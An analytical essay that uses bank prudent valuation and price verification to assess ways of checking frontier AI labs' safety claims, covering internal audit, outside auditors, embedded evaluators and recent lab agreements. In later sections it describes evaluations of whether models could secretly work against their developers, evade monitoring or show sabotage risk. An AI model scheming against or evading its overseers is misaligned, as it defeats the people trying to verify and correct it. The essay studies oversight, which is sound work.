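The desk has lost $2 million of reported profit before the bank has sold a single bond. The last $0.6 million comes out of the bank's capital rather than its profit, so the traders won't notice it unless the bank charges desks for the capital they use. The bank will notice, because its Common Equity Tier 1 capital must be at least 4.5% of its risk-weighted assets, which are its assets counted in proportion to their riskiness. At that minimum, $0.6 million of capital would support about $13 million of risk-weighted assets. This may be the most interesting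 part of the arrangement for anyone hoping to check AI labs' claims in a similar way, because uncertainty about a price reduces the bank's profit and capital without anyone having to prove that the trader was wrong.

The European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU agency that drafted the detailed rules, accepted that a bank cannot statistically achieve a specified level of certainty for most positions with uncertain values (EBA, 2015). It set the 90% target anyway because it thought a target was the best way to get banks to interpret "prudent" consistently.

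### Adding up the doubts

The bond's shortfall belongs to one of nine categories, which the bank works out every quarter.

| Category | What it covers | How it enters the total |
|---|---|---|
| Market price uncertainty | The range of prices at which the bank might sell | Half the sum of the individual amounts |
| Close-out costs | Doubt about the gap between bid and offer | Half the sum |
| Model risk | Other models that buyers might use | Half the sum |
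| Unearned credit spreads | Doubt about expected losses if derivatives counterparties default | Split among the three categories above |
| Investing and funding costs | Doubt about the cost of funding positions | Split among the same three |
| Concentrated positions | Holdings that would take more than ten days to sell | Full sum |
| Future administrative costs | Staff and hedging costs for positions the bank may have to keep | Full sum |
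| Early termination | Losses when clients end trades early | In full, estimated from past cases |
| Operational risk | Losses from faults in the valuation process | Usually 10% of the totals for market price uncertainty and close-out costs |

The bank then adds the nine totals. The bond's $0.6 million contributes $0.3 million for market price uncertainty and $30,000 for operational risk. It can contribute nothing for close-out costs, because the 99.9 is already a selling price.

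The halving allows for diversification, since a bank is unlikely to get a bad price on everything at once. For twenty positions like this one, with shortfalls that add up to $12 million, the rule gives $6 million regardless of how the errors are related. The 90% shortfall on all twenty together would be about $2.7 million ($0.6 million × √20) if the errors were independent and followed a bell curve, and the full $12 million if they all went wrong together.

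In a crisis the higher figure is closer to the truth. Yet in May 2020, soon after the pandemic disrupted markets, the European Commission raised the discount from 50% to 66% until the end of that year. The deduction for the bond would have fallen from $0.3 million to about $0.2 million. The change spared banks some capital when they were short of it, but it also made the deduction smaller when prices were least reliable.

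Banks can choose between two formulas for the discount. Write FV for the fair value in the accounts, PV for the prudent value, EV for the average of the plausible values and α for the discount:

- Method 1: deduction = (1 − α) × (FV − PV)
- Method 2: deduction = (FV − PV) − α × (EV − PV), or zero if that is negative

For the bond, FV and EV are both 100.2, so the two methods give the same deduction. If the bank had valued the bond more cautiously in its accounts, at 100.0, Method 1 would give a deduction of 0.05 points, or $100,000, and Method 2 would give zero. The EBA wanted Method 2 so that a bank with cautious accounts wouldn't get a smaller diversification benefit than one that used the average.

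### When the bank cannot estimate a range

Some positions have too few prices to construct a range. The bank then uses expert judgement, still aiming at 90%, and must tell its supervisor where and how it did so. It can borrow data from similar instruments, shift an input in the cautious direction, or look for a natural limit. For example, an ordinary option to buy a share can't be worth more than the share.

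Under the Commission's regulation, a bank checks its experts' estimates of model risk once a year by applying its judgement-based method to a sample of models for which it can also calculate a proper range. If the experts' estimates are well below the calculated figures, the bank has little reason to trust their estimates for the other models. The check works only if the two groups of models are reasonably alike, and the models for which the bank cannot calculate a range are probably the more unusual ones.

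A bank has a strong reason to find evidence for its prices, because the deduction is much larger if it cannot apply the normal methods to a position at all. For a bond, the deduction is then the whole unrealised profit plus 25% of the remaining value. Suppose the bank paid 98 for its bonds, or $196 million. Its unrealised profit is $4.4 million, and a quarter of the remaining $196 million is $49 million, so it would have to deduct $53.4 million instead of $0.6 million.

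Smaller banks can avoid nearly all of this work. If a bank's fair-valued assets and liabilities total less than €15 billion, it may deduct a flat 0.1% of that total. For the bond position, that would be about $200,000, whether the bond trades every minute or hasn't traded for weeks. A banking group above the limit must use the full method throughout the group, which stops it from moving doubtful positions into a small subsidiary to use the flat rate.

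How much judgement to allow is still in dispute. The EBA (2024) proposed amendments to reduce the variation in banks' deductions, along with special rules for "extraordinary circumstances". One *Response to consultation on Regulatory Technical Standards on prudent valuation* objected to classing price data more than a month old as expert judgement. It argued that banks would end up favouring non-binding consensus prices over actual trades. The complaint is fair, because supervisors have also been urging banks to rely less on consensus prices. In June 2026, *Illiquid assets pricing still needs expert judgement, say banks* (Clancy, 2026) reported that regulators still wanted more transparency while some prices remained hard to obtain. The only amendment that the EBA's *Regulatory Technical Standards on prudent valuation* lists as in force is the 2020 one.

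If the bank has deferred $1 million of profit on the ten-year option because of doubt about volatility, that money isn't in its capital, so deducting more for the same doubt seems to count it twice. The regulation lets a bank reduce the deduction by adjustments it has already made to fair value for the same source of doubt, but it isn't obvious that a deferral qualifies. The European Central Bank, which supervises the euro area's largest banks, formally raised this question in the EBA's *Offset of Additional Value Adjustments (AVA) against day one profits deferral*.

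### Reserves that are too small or too large

A desk that wants a bigger bonus this year will argue for small reserves and early releases. Setting reserves too high is a less obvious abuse, because a large reserve looks responsible. Suppose a desk earns $50 million one year and $10 million the next. If the bank reserves $20 million more than it needs in the first year and releases it in the second, it reports $30 million in both years. A volatile business then looks steady to shareholders, and nobody asks why profit fell by 80%.

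Traders who have already met their profit target for the year may welcome such a cushion, for the same reason they mark positions low in December. Senior executives may like it even more, since investors tend to reward steady profits. Taking the decision to release reserves away from traders doesn't remove this temptation, because valuation control often reports to one of those executives.

Under the Basel Committee's rule against cushions, a bank should adjust fair value only if the adjustment improves the estimate. The bank also has to document its adjustments, so an auditor can ask what the $20 million was for. Under the EU rules, a bank can count a reserve against the capital deduction only if it can link the reserve to a particular category of uncertainty. No deduction can be negative, so excessive caution on one position can't offset optimism on another.

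Prudent valuation also removes the best excuse for setting reserves too high. A finance director who worries that a valuation of 100.2 is optimistic can leave it in the accounts and take the deduction from regulatory capital instead, where reversing it cannot inflate next year's profit.

A bank can also check its 90% prices against its own sales. If the prices are right, about five of every 50 sales should come in below them. Assuming the sales are independent, the chance that none do is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, so that result suggests the prices are too low. Ten or more would come in below only about 2% of the time, which suggests the prices are too high. The European Commission requires a looser check, a review of new deals to see whether the bank's valuations of similar positions are still prudent. The 90% test needs many sales, but a bank might sell something like the ten-year option only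 once in a decade, so an excessive reserve for it could go unnoticed for years.

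## The case for a verification team inside the lab

A lab could copy the basic arrangement of valuation control right away by hiring a small verification team, keeping it out of the research and product groups, and having it check safety claims before executives rely on them. Supporters of this approach think insiders are best placed to do that work because they can keep pace with training, look at whatever they need without secrets leaving the lab, and catch mistakes before the lab decides whether to release a model.

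Verification has to keep pace with models that change quickly. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that major models come out roughly every 110 days and that the computing power used in training grows four- to fivefold a year. At that rate, about three major models would come out between a reviewer's annual visits. Even the rapid reviews that auditors use for emerging problems take six to eight weeks, or 38% to 51% of a 110-day cycle. A permanent team could test the copies of a model that a lab saves during training and might notice a jump in ability before the model was finished.

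Insiders can also see more than outsiders. Labs guard a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, more closely than anything else, because anyone who stole them could run the model without the lab's safeguards. Outsiders usually have to work without access to such secrets. When Apollo Research studied deceptive behaviour in two OpenAI models, Gomez and colleagues note, OpenAI limited how long and how fast Apollo could read the models' internal reasoning. METR reviewed OpenAI's tests of another model, gpt-oss-120b, from the methodology alone. Both arrangements were useful, but an employee could have asked more questions the next day. Embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work in the lab with nearly the same access as employees, would share some of this advantage.

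Anthropic's missing bioweapon filters show why timing matters. If the 133 million unfiltered exchanges that The Next Web reported were spread evenly over the eleven months, a monthly check that the filters were running would have caught the problem after about 12 million exchanges, and an automated daily check after about 400,000. Neither check requires a deep understanding of the model, but whoever runs it must be able to see the contractors' traffic.

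### Checking the number or checking the process

Proposals for an internal check often fail to distinguish two jobs that banks keep separate. Each month, valuation control finds its own price for a bond and compares it with the trader's. Internal audit periodically reviews whether controls such as valuation control are working.

Suppose a model's developers try it on 100 hacking tasks and report that it solved 12, and the lab treats 25 as its danger threshold. An internal auditor asks whether the lab has a written testing procedure, whether the developers followed it and whether the right manager signed the result. Everything is in order. A verification team takes the same model, gives it better tools and more attempts, and solves 31. Treating the tasks as independent, the standard error of the difference is

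√(0.12 × 0.88/100 + 0.31 × 0.69/100) ≈ 0.057, or about 5.7 tasks.

The gap of 19 tasks is more than three times that, so it is unlikely to be luck. The developers' elicitation was probably weak, and the model is over the threshold even though the audit found nothing wrong.

Recomputing also has limits. If the lab never tests for some dangerous ability, the verification team has no number to compare with its own. The team might also report the gap of 19 to a research director who ignores it. An auditor could find both faults by asking how the lab chooses its tests and what happened to last year's disagreements. A lab needs both checks, because with only the audit it could receive a clean report about a badly wrong number.

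### Schuett's proposal

Much of this view comes from *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2024). Schuett had already applied the three lines model to AI companies, and this article concentrates on the third line, internal audit. It argues that boards need this function because outside directors work part-time and depend on executives for information, and executives may tell them what they want to hear. A chief risk officer would report to the board on how large the risks are, and the head of internal audit would report on how far to trust those estimates.

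Schuett's example is OpenAI's crisis of November 2023. Directors reportedly felt that chief executive Sam Altman had withheld information, and they dismissed him but then had to resign themselves. Schuett says it is hard to tell whether internal audit would have changed anything.

Nearly all the tasks on Schuett's list are auditing. Internal auditors would examine how the lab decides which capabilities to test, sit in on discussions of the results, and use interviews and documents to check whether the lab follows its own safety policy. They would also hear from whistleblowers. An engineer who thought a model was showing signs of seeking power, and whose manager wanted to release it anyway, could go to them without taking secrets outside the lab. Schuett suggests that auditors with enough technical skill might also test a model for deception themselves, which would be closer to recomputing.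 But that would depend on whom the lab hires, and few people know both AI and auditing.

The evidence that any of this works is thin. Schuett cites studies that link internal audit to stronger controls, better fraud prevention and better financial results, but this may be because well-run companies are more likely to have good auditors. In one of the studies, of 37 multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited ones, but they may have been mistaken. Nobody seems to have published a high-quality study of whether the three lines model as a whole reduces risk, and its advocates concede this. Schuett argues that labs should adopt an established practice before inventing new ones, even if it turns out not to be enough.

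Ben Robinson and James Ginns also apply the three lines model to these companies, in *Transforming risk governance at frontier AI companies*. Under this model, a second-line team can recompute results and the third line can audit that team.

### What an internal team would examine

Gomez and colleagues work through the practical choices that Schuett left open. They divide the possible subjects of an internal audit into three levels.

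| Level | What auditors examine | How quickly findings go out of date | Cost | What they still won't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether tests of dangerous capabilities reflect real behaviour, and whether filters hold under attack | Quickly | High | Whether someone could steal the weights |
| System | Access controls, logging, monitoring and response to incidents | More slowly | Medium | How often jailbreaks succeed |
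| Governance | Who makes decisions, with what information, and whether the lab keeps its commitments | Slowest | Low | Whether the technical controls work |

Gomez and colleagues warn against stopping at governance, where a lab would be tempted to start because it is cheap and disturbs nobody. They point to Equifax, the credit-reporting company, which had risk registers and written procedures for handling incidents. In 2017, attackers still got in through known vulnerabilities that Equifax hadn't patched.

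They favour an internal head of audit who brings in outside specialists for particular jobs. Purely internal auditors know the lab well and add little security risk, but outsiders may suspect them of "marking one's own homework". Many would probably come from the lab's own safety teams, and might then have to review controls they recently helped to design. A cooling-off period would help, but in a small field it would also temporarily exclude some of the most knowledgeable people.

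How often to audit depends on how fast the subject changes. Across industries, auditors typically review high-risk areas once a year and low-risk ones every two or three years. Gomez and colleagues think annual reviews suit governance and stable systems, and that the fastest-moving risks may need quarterly ones, particularly after an incident or an unexpected gain in capability. They also discuss continuous auditing, in which software tests controls all the time. This spares staff repeated requests for logs and reports, but somebody has to check the auditing software.

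Gomez and colleagues sort the information an auditor needs into four types: organisation charts, written procedures, interviews and incident records, and technical material such as test results, logs and weights. An auditor who sees only the written procedures can judge whether a control looks sensible, but learns little about whether anyone follows it. Without technical access, an auditor can give hardly any assurance about the model itself. When a lab restricts access, Gomez and colleagues want auditors to say so openly and offer only "limited assurance".

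Gomez and colleagues mostly propose auditing, although a model-level audit may involve rerunning tests. Their proposal differs most clearly from a bank's practice in its timetable. They reserve continuous checking mainly for system controls and would review even the riskiest model-level work quarterly. A bank reprices its positions at least monthly and audits the repricing less often. A lab that wanted the equivalent of valuation control would have to retest its models much more often than Gomez and colleagues suggest.

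### What labs have now

Some labs already have teams that do part of this. Anthropic has an alignment stress-testing team, whose job, according to Schuett, is to show by experiment how the company's alignment methods could fail. The team also wrote an internal review of the company's 2025 pilot report on sabotage risk. Because it runs its own experiments, it comes closer to recomputing than a colleague who only criticises a draft. But its mandate is narrower than that of a bank's valuation control team, which checks every position carried at fair value rather than choosing which ones to examine.

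Schuett also mentions "assurance evaluations", which Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in 2024. Before a lab deploys a model, a separate team tests it with prompts that the developers haven't seen. Developers can't tune a model to pass a test they don't have, just as a trader can't copy a broker's quote that hasn't arrived. Google DeepMind also had a Responsibility and Safety Council at the time, but Schuett thought it was mostly concerned with upholding the company's ethics principles.

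OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, which makes it more like JPMorganChase's Valuation Governance Forum than the bank's Valuation Control Group. A committee like this can ask hard questions, but it needs someone else to produce an independent number.

Most companies had promised little of this in writing by the end of 2025. Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the twelve companies they assessed 0% for internal audit. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also 0%, although Anthropic scored 75%. These scores measure published commitments, so a company with a good internal team could still have scored 0%.

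The same study contains some encouragement for people who hold this view. A company that matched the best score on each governance criterion would get 75%, compared with a median of 20%. That was the widest gap in the four areas the study covered. Stelling and colleagues suggest this may be because companies can borrow governance practices from older industries, while some methods for analysing AI risk still have to be developed.

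### The December deadlines

Six companies have now promised to set up an internal verification team. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that on 29 September 2026 the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president, signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. Under the accord, each company should have internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use. An internal team should check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems. An outside auditor should assess the controls independently, and an independent committee of the board should receive reports from everyone involved.

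The internal team in that text is an audit team that checks whether the monitoring works, with no stated duty to repeat any measurement of a model. However, the White House described it differently on 3 December, when the companies accepted a timetable. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the purpose of both the internal team and the outside auditor is "to monitor model safety". Under the accord, the controls themselves are supposed to monitor models. A company could read the December wording as permission to give its existing safety staff a new title, and then nobody inside would be checking their work.

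The companies have until 31 December 2026 to form the team, hire the auditor, and announce a plan and timeline for their technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance. Stan (2026), in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December*, points out that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

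Four weeks is a short time to recruit people with rare skills, even for those that have known about the commitment since September. Many companies will probably staff the team by transferring people from the groups it is supposed to check.

### What the law requires

Legal duties on internal governance also favour auditing. A company can show that it complies with the EU's AI Act by signing the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Gomez and colleagues write that the code's commitment 8 requires a signatory to define and document who is responsible for assessing how it identifies, reduces and monitors systemic risks. The results must go to the board or an equivalent body. The company can choose how to organise the assessment and whether employees or outsiders do it. It could meet this duty by thoroughly reviewing its processes, without having a second team rerun any dangerous-capability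 test.

California's SB 53 works mainly through disclosure. Stelling and colleagues explain that large developers must publish a framework describing how they manage risk, including risk from models they use only internally, and that the state can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. It is still legally unclear what counts as a violation, but a lab that promised a verification team in its framework and then didn't staff it might be fined. The law could therefore give such a promise some force, though it also gives lawyers a reason to keep the promise vague. For companies this large, a public finding of a violation matters more than the fine.

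### Does an internal team only add friction?

Schuett admits that many researchers and executives would find an internal team annoying. Internal audit can seem bureaucratic, and people may resist it if they fear it will expose flaws in their work. It can also delay releases. OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and refinement before releasing GPT-4. Schuett thinks internal auditors would plausibly have found flaws in some of the methods, and that repeating the assessment could have taken weeks or months more.

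Schuett replies that such a delay can be in a company's own interest. Alphabet's shares fell 9%, or about $100 billion, after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. This is a weak example, because everyone could see Bard's mistakes. If a lab underestimates how much its model could help someone make a biological weapon, investors may not find out for years, so the share price gives executives little reason to wait for a second opinion. The interests of people outside the lab are a much better reason for delay than those of its shareholders.

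How much a verification team disrupts the lab also depends on which job it does. Gomez and colleagues worry that frequent audits would take up safety and engineering staff's time with interviews, document requests and follow-up. Recomputing results takes much less of their time. Valuation control mainly contacts the trading desk about marks that fail its checks. A verification team could likewise run its own tests on a saved copy of a model and contact the developers only when its results differ from theirs by more than an agreed tolerance. If it started after training ended and took two weeks, it would take up 13% of a 110-day release cycle. If it had been testing saved copies throughout training and needed only three days at the end, it would take up less than 3%. Labs have recently accepted much larger interruptions, including OpenAI's pause of its largest reinforcement learning run in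 August.

The more serious drawback is that staffing a verification team weakens the lab's original tests, because both need the people who are best at drawing dangerous abilities out of a model. Suppose one large team would detect a dangerous ability 80% of the time, and two smaller teams would each detect it 70% of the time. If the smaller teams' failures are independent, both miss it only 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time, compared with 20% for the large team. But if they use the same prompts and tools, they will tend to miss the same things. In the worst case, both miss the ability 30% of the time, and the lab would have done better to keep everyone on one team.

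## The case for outside auditors

A verification team reports to the lab, and everyone else learns what it found only if the lab publishes it. Supporters of outside auditing think that making the team more skilled can't solve this problem. Investors, regulators and the public need a reason to believe the lab, and an employee can't give them one because the lab controls what happens to any bad news the employee reports.

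Suppose that before any testing, an outsider puts the chance that a new model is dangerous at 10%. The lab's verification team catches 80% of dangerous models and never raises a false alarm. The lab then announces that the model is safe. If the lab always publishes what its team finds, the chance that the model is dangerous despite the announcement is

(0.10 × 0.20) / (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90) ≈ 2%.

If executives would suppress half of the bad findings, 60% of dangerous models would get the same reassuring announcement, and the chance that the model is dangerous rises to about 6%. If they would suppress all of them, the announcement carries no information and the chance stays at 10%. The team is equally good in all three cases. The outsider can't tell which kind of lab made the announcement, and a better team wouldn't change that.

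Employees can go public, but they risk their jobs, and a dismissal can leave outsiders more confused. OpenAI and the three safety researchers it dismissed in October 2026 still disagree about why they were dismissed.

### Auditors and supervisors in banking

External auditors examine whether a bank's price verification works, so depositors don't have to rely on the bank's valuation control alone. Supervisors read the auditors' reports, which is how the UK regulator learned that back-testing was weak at some banks. Supervisors can also impose penalties, as the FSA did when it fined Credit Suisse.

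An auditor can work from a sample because the bank's valuation control group has already checked everything else. Without that group, the auditor would have to price the whole book or accept the traders' marks. Banking is therefore a good argument for adding outside auditors to an internal team, but not for replacing the team with them.

### What an audit would cover

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) is the fullest proposal for auditing AI labs. It proposes that outsiders with deep access to private information verify a lab's safety and security claims and judge its systems and practices against relevant standards. Several of the 48 authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, three organisations that assess AI models, so they know the work well but also stand to benefit from more of it.

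Outside auditors would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks; a model behaving in ways its developer didn't intend; theft of a model or of users' data; and harm that emerges from widespread use, such as addiction to AI. For each, the auditor would verify the company's claims and compare its conduct with its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

Auditors would examine the whole company. Brundage and colleagues point out that a model can cause harm even if the lab never releases it, so good test results on the public model are not enough. Auditors would also look at the lab's computing hardware and how its managers make safety decisions.

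Not every audit justifies the same confidence, so Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs.

| Level | What the auditor can do | Recommendation in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Assess mainly the properties of a particular system, relying heavily on information from the company | The starting point for all frontier AI; already the best of current practice |
| AAL-2 | See more private information, rely less on the company's statements and assess risks across the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
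| AAL-3 | Take still less for granted, across the company's systems and processes | Not yet feasible; run pilots |
| AAL-4 | Rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible; run pilots later |

An auditor at AAL-1 is much like a price checker who gets the list of positions from the trading desk. The checker may find every wrong price on the list and still not know about a trade the desk left off. Brundage and colleagues concede that nobody can yet rule out this kind of deception at an AI lab, so auditors can give only limited assurance today, even when their work is excellent.

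Supporters of an internal team say that outside reviews are too slow for models that change every few months. Brundage and colleagues would attach explicit conditions to each finding and let it lapse automatically when those conditions no longer hold. If an auditor approves a safeguard for one model in March and the lab replaces the model in May, the approval ends in May. Auditors would review slow-moving matters such as governance periodically, start a new review after a release or a serious incident, and use software to monitor what changes daily. This would work only if the lab gave the auditors a permanent connection to its systems, a much bigger request than an annual visit.

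### Who would check the auditors

A lab that expects one firm to judge it harshly can look for a more lenient one. The FRONTIER Act, a US bill, would rely on licensed verification organisations, outside bodies that need official permission to check labs' claims. If an authority can withdraw a firm's licence for approving every claim it checks, the firm has a reason not to be lenient. For now, labs choose their own assessors and negotiate the terms contract by contract.

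Brundage and colleagues similarly recommend an accreditation programme for auditors and a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit companies listed in the US. The non-profit could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. They also want standard terms of engagement, so that a lab can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and cooling-off periods for people who move between labs and auditors.

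Government testers wouldn't need labs' fees, but they could face political pressure. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free of both commercial and political influence. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and made it the industry's main point of contact in government and a tester of its models. Because the department is responsible for promoting American business, the centre would find it hard to guarantee its independence, particularly if a bad result would hurt a leading American company.

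### METR's terms at Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to admit embedded evaluators and cited the supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent. The following month, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive "employee-like access". METR had already been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports, beginning with its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

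Anthropic's terms for METR are generous by industry standards. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. METR publishes its own conclusions, and Anthropic gave up any right to veto them. Anthropic can require redactions, but only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architectures. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material.

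Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison with bank supervisors because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Gyges is right about this difference, since a bank can't ask its supervisor to leave after a bad report.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the company's description of their access, which includes saved copies of models, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with the researchers responsible. Each assessor gets what its evaluation needs. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

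Apollo is sending six people for four months to find out whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers. It will assess four claims: that training gave the models no incentive to do this, that tough tests don't bring it out, that no model has tried it inside the company, and that monitoring would detect the reasoning behind an attempt. Each claim is specific enough that Apollo could find it false. METR will search OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far for misbehaviour that the company's tests and monitors may have missed, and will set its own priorities within that run. It has also preliminarily agreed to assess OpenAI's monitoring.

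Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will share its findings mainly with OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to make improvements, although it also plans to publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work, and cites a press report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. An evaluator that might one day sell itself to the company it evaluates has a good reason to stay on friendly terms with that company.

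OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unflattering. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo establishes it independently.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week in September. If Apollo finds the gap in the logs, it can report the gap. If the logs are missing, Apollo has to ask OpenAI for an attestation. OpenAI may confirm the engineer's account, which would mean formally acknowledging an embarrassing fact. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can tell readers so and explain how this limits its conclusions, but it can't repeat what the engineer said.

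The rule has a sensible purpose, since engineers can misremember and Apollo might otherwise publish gossip. It also encourages Apollo to look for records, which are usually better evidence. But it gives OpenAI the most control when employees know something that nobody wrote down, which is when their accounts matter most. A refusal would at least be a public warning, provided Apollo can describe the subject clearly enough for readers to see what is missing.

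### Who pays

Anthropic also pays the consulting firm Accenture to work as an embedded evaluator. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic, when announcing the arrangement, said that pooled or government funding would be better and that no standards for such work exist yet.

An evaluator hired by a lab can lose money by criticizing it. Suppose an evaluator earns $5 million a year from a lab, and a harsh report raises the chance of losing next year's contract from 10% to 40%. The report then costs the evaluator an expected $1.5 million (0.3 × $5 million) of next year's revenue. If all the labs instead paid into a fund and somebody else assigned the evaluators, a harsh report would cost the evaluator nothing. Companies have long hired their own auditors, but those auditors also have to worry about inspectors and lawsuits, while AI evaluators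 so far have little reason to worry about either.

Anthropic doesn't pay METR for its embedded work, and METR accepts no donations from AI companies or their employees, according to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026). METR's money comes from individuals, charities and public bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute.

METR still depends on the labs for the access it needs to evaluate their models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that METR has acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre which also hosts some lab staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to step aside.

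Part of the problem is that few people can do this work. During METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic, one team member was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict of interest review that person's work. A strict cooling-off rule would have prevented the situation, but it would also have shrunk a very small pool of candidates.

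The same assessment gives a rough idea of how many people auditing would require. Bot Mutiny puts the team at about two and a half full-time staff for a little over eleven weeks, or about 28 person-weeks, to study one question at one lab. The White House accord commits six companies to hire an outside auditor by 31 December. If each of them needed one project of that size for each of Brundage and colleagues' four kinds of risk, the total would be

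6 × 4 × 28 = 672 person-weeks,

or about 14 people working for a year. Repeating the exercise for every major model, at one every 110 days, would take about 46 people. That is a minimum, because no single question covers a whole category of risk, and a realistic number could be several times higher. It would still be tiny by the standards of financial auditing. The shortage is of people who are good at the work, and money alone won't produce them by the end of December.

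METR is working at both Anthropic and OpenAI. If its methods have a blind spot, both labs will have the same blind spot, as banks that rely on one consensus pricing service can all use the same wrong price.

### A right answer with weak evidence

METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report shows what an outsider can add. In the report's section on automated research, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. In May, METR concluded that the section did not adequately support this claim.

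Many of the faults were in a survey of Anthropic's staff about their use of the model. METR objected to the small sample, the wording and the coarse answer options, and had found in earlier research that people are bad at judging such things. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

If 18% of a company's staff thought the model could replace a researcher, a random sample of 15 employees would still include none of them about 5% of the time (0.82¹⁵ ≈ 0.05). A unanimous "no" from 15 employees therefore can't confidently rule out that almost a fifth of the company disagrees. With 150 unanimous answers, the share of staff who could be missed with the same probability falls to 2%.

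METR also found a gap in the argument, which focused on AI taking over research completely and left out the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research well before then.

The reviewers nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. They would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone, but METR's own evaluations had since indicated that the model couldn't automate research in key areas, and nobody had publicly reported it doing so. The claim would have passed a bank's tolerance test, because the lab's answer matched the independent one. METR still rejected Anthropic's argument for it, which matters because Anthropic would presumably use a similar survey to judge its next, more capable model.

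Outsiders could do this only because Anthropic gave them access to unpublished material. METR lists, among other material, an internal review of the report, some results from monitoring for faster AI research, and the survey questions. The miscounted answer had reached the published report despite Anthropic's internal review. METR also produced a second review to reflect changes Anthropic planned to make, but told readers to rely on the first, which judged the report as originally written. If a later review could replace the first, a lab could correct its report after the audit and leave no trace of what the auditor found.

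### The evidence behind the redactions

In its next large project, the autumn assessment, METR examined how much faster Anthropic was improving its models. Its staff saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and internal training data, and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times that pace wouldn't have surprised them.

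The work revealed a difference between what Anthropic had told the public and what it had written privately. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version of the company's August risk report described AI as making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

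The public statement was literally true, but twice the earlier pace is also one of the thresholds in Anthropic's policy. By the policy's illustration, a year at 1.97 times the earlier pace would produce a 76-fold gain in effective scale, compared with 81-fold at the threshold. A bank would recognise this as a mark just inside the tolerance. Readers of the public report could not have known how close the estimate was to the threshold, and an employee who knew had no right to publish it.

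METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of progress in algorithms and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could help other developers go faster. For this assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, a much broader right than it has under the terms it announced in October for METR's embedded team.

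Readers are left with benchmark evidence that can't settle whether Anthropic has reached a factor of 2. METR's main estimate is 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the same data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Readers therefore have to decide how far to trust METR, which said that they had to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. Brinsa adds that the team was not unanimous.

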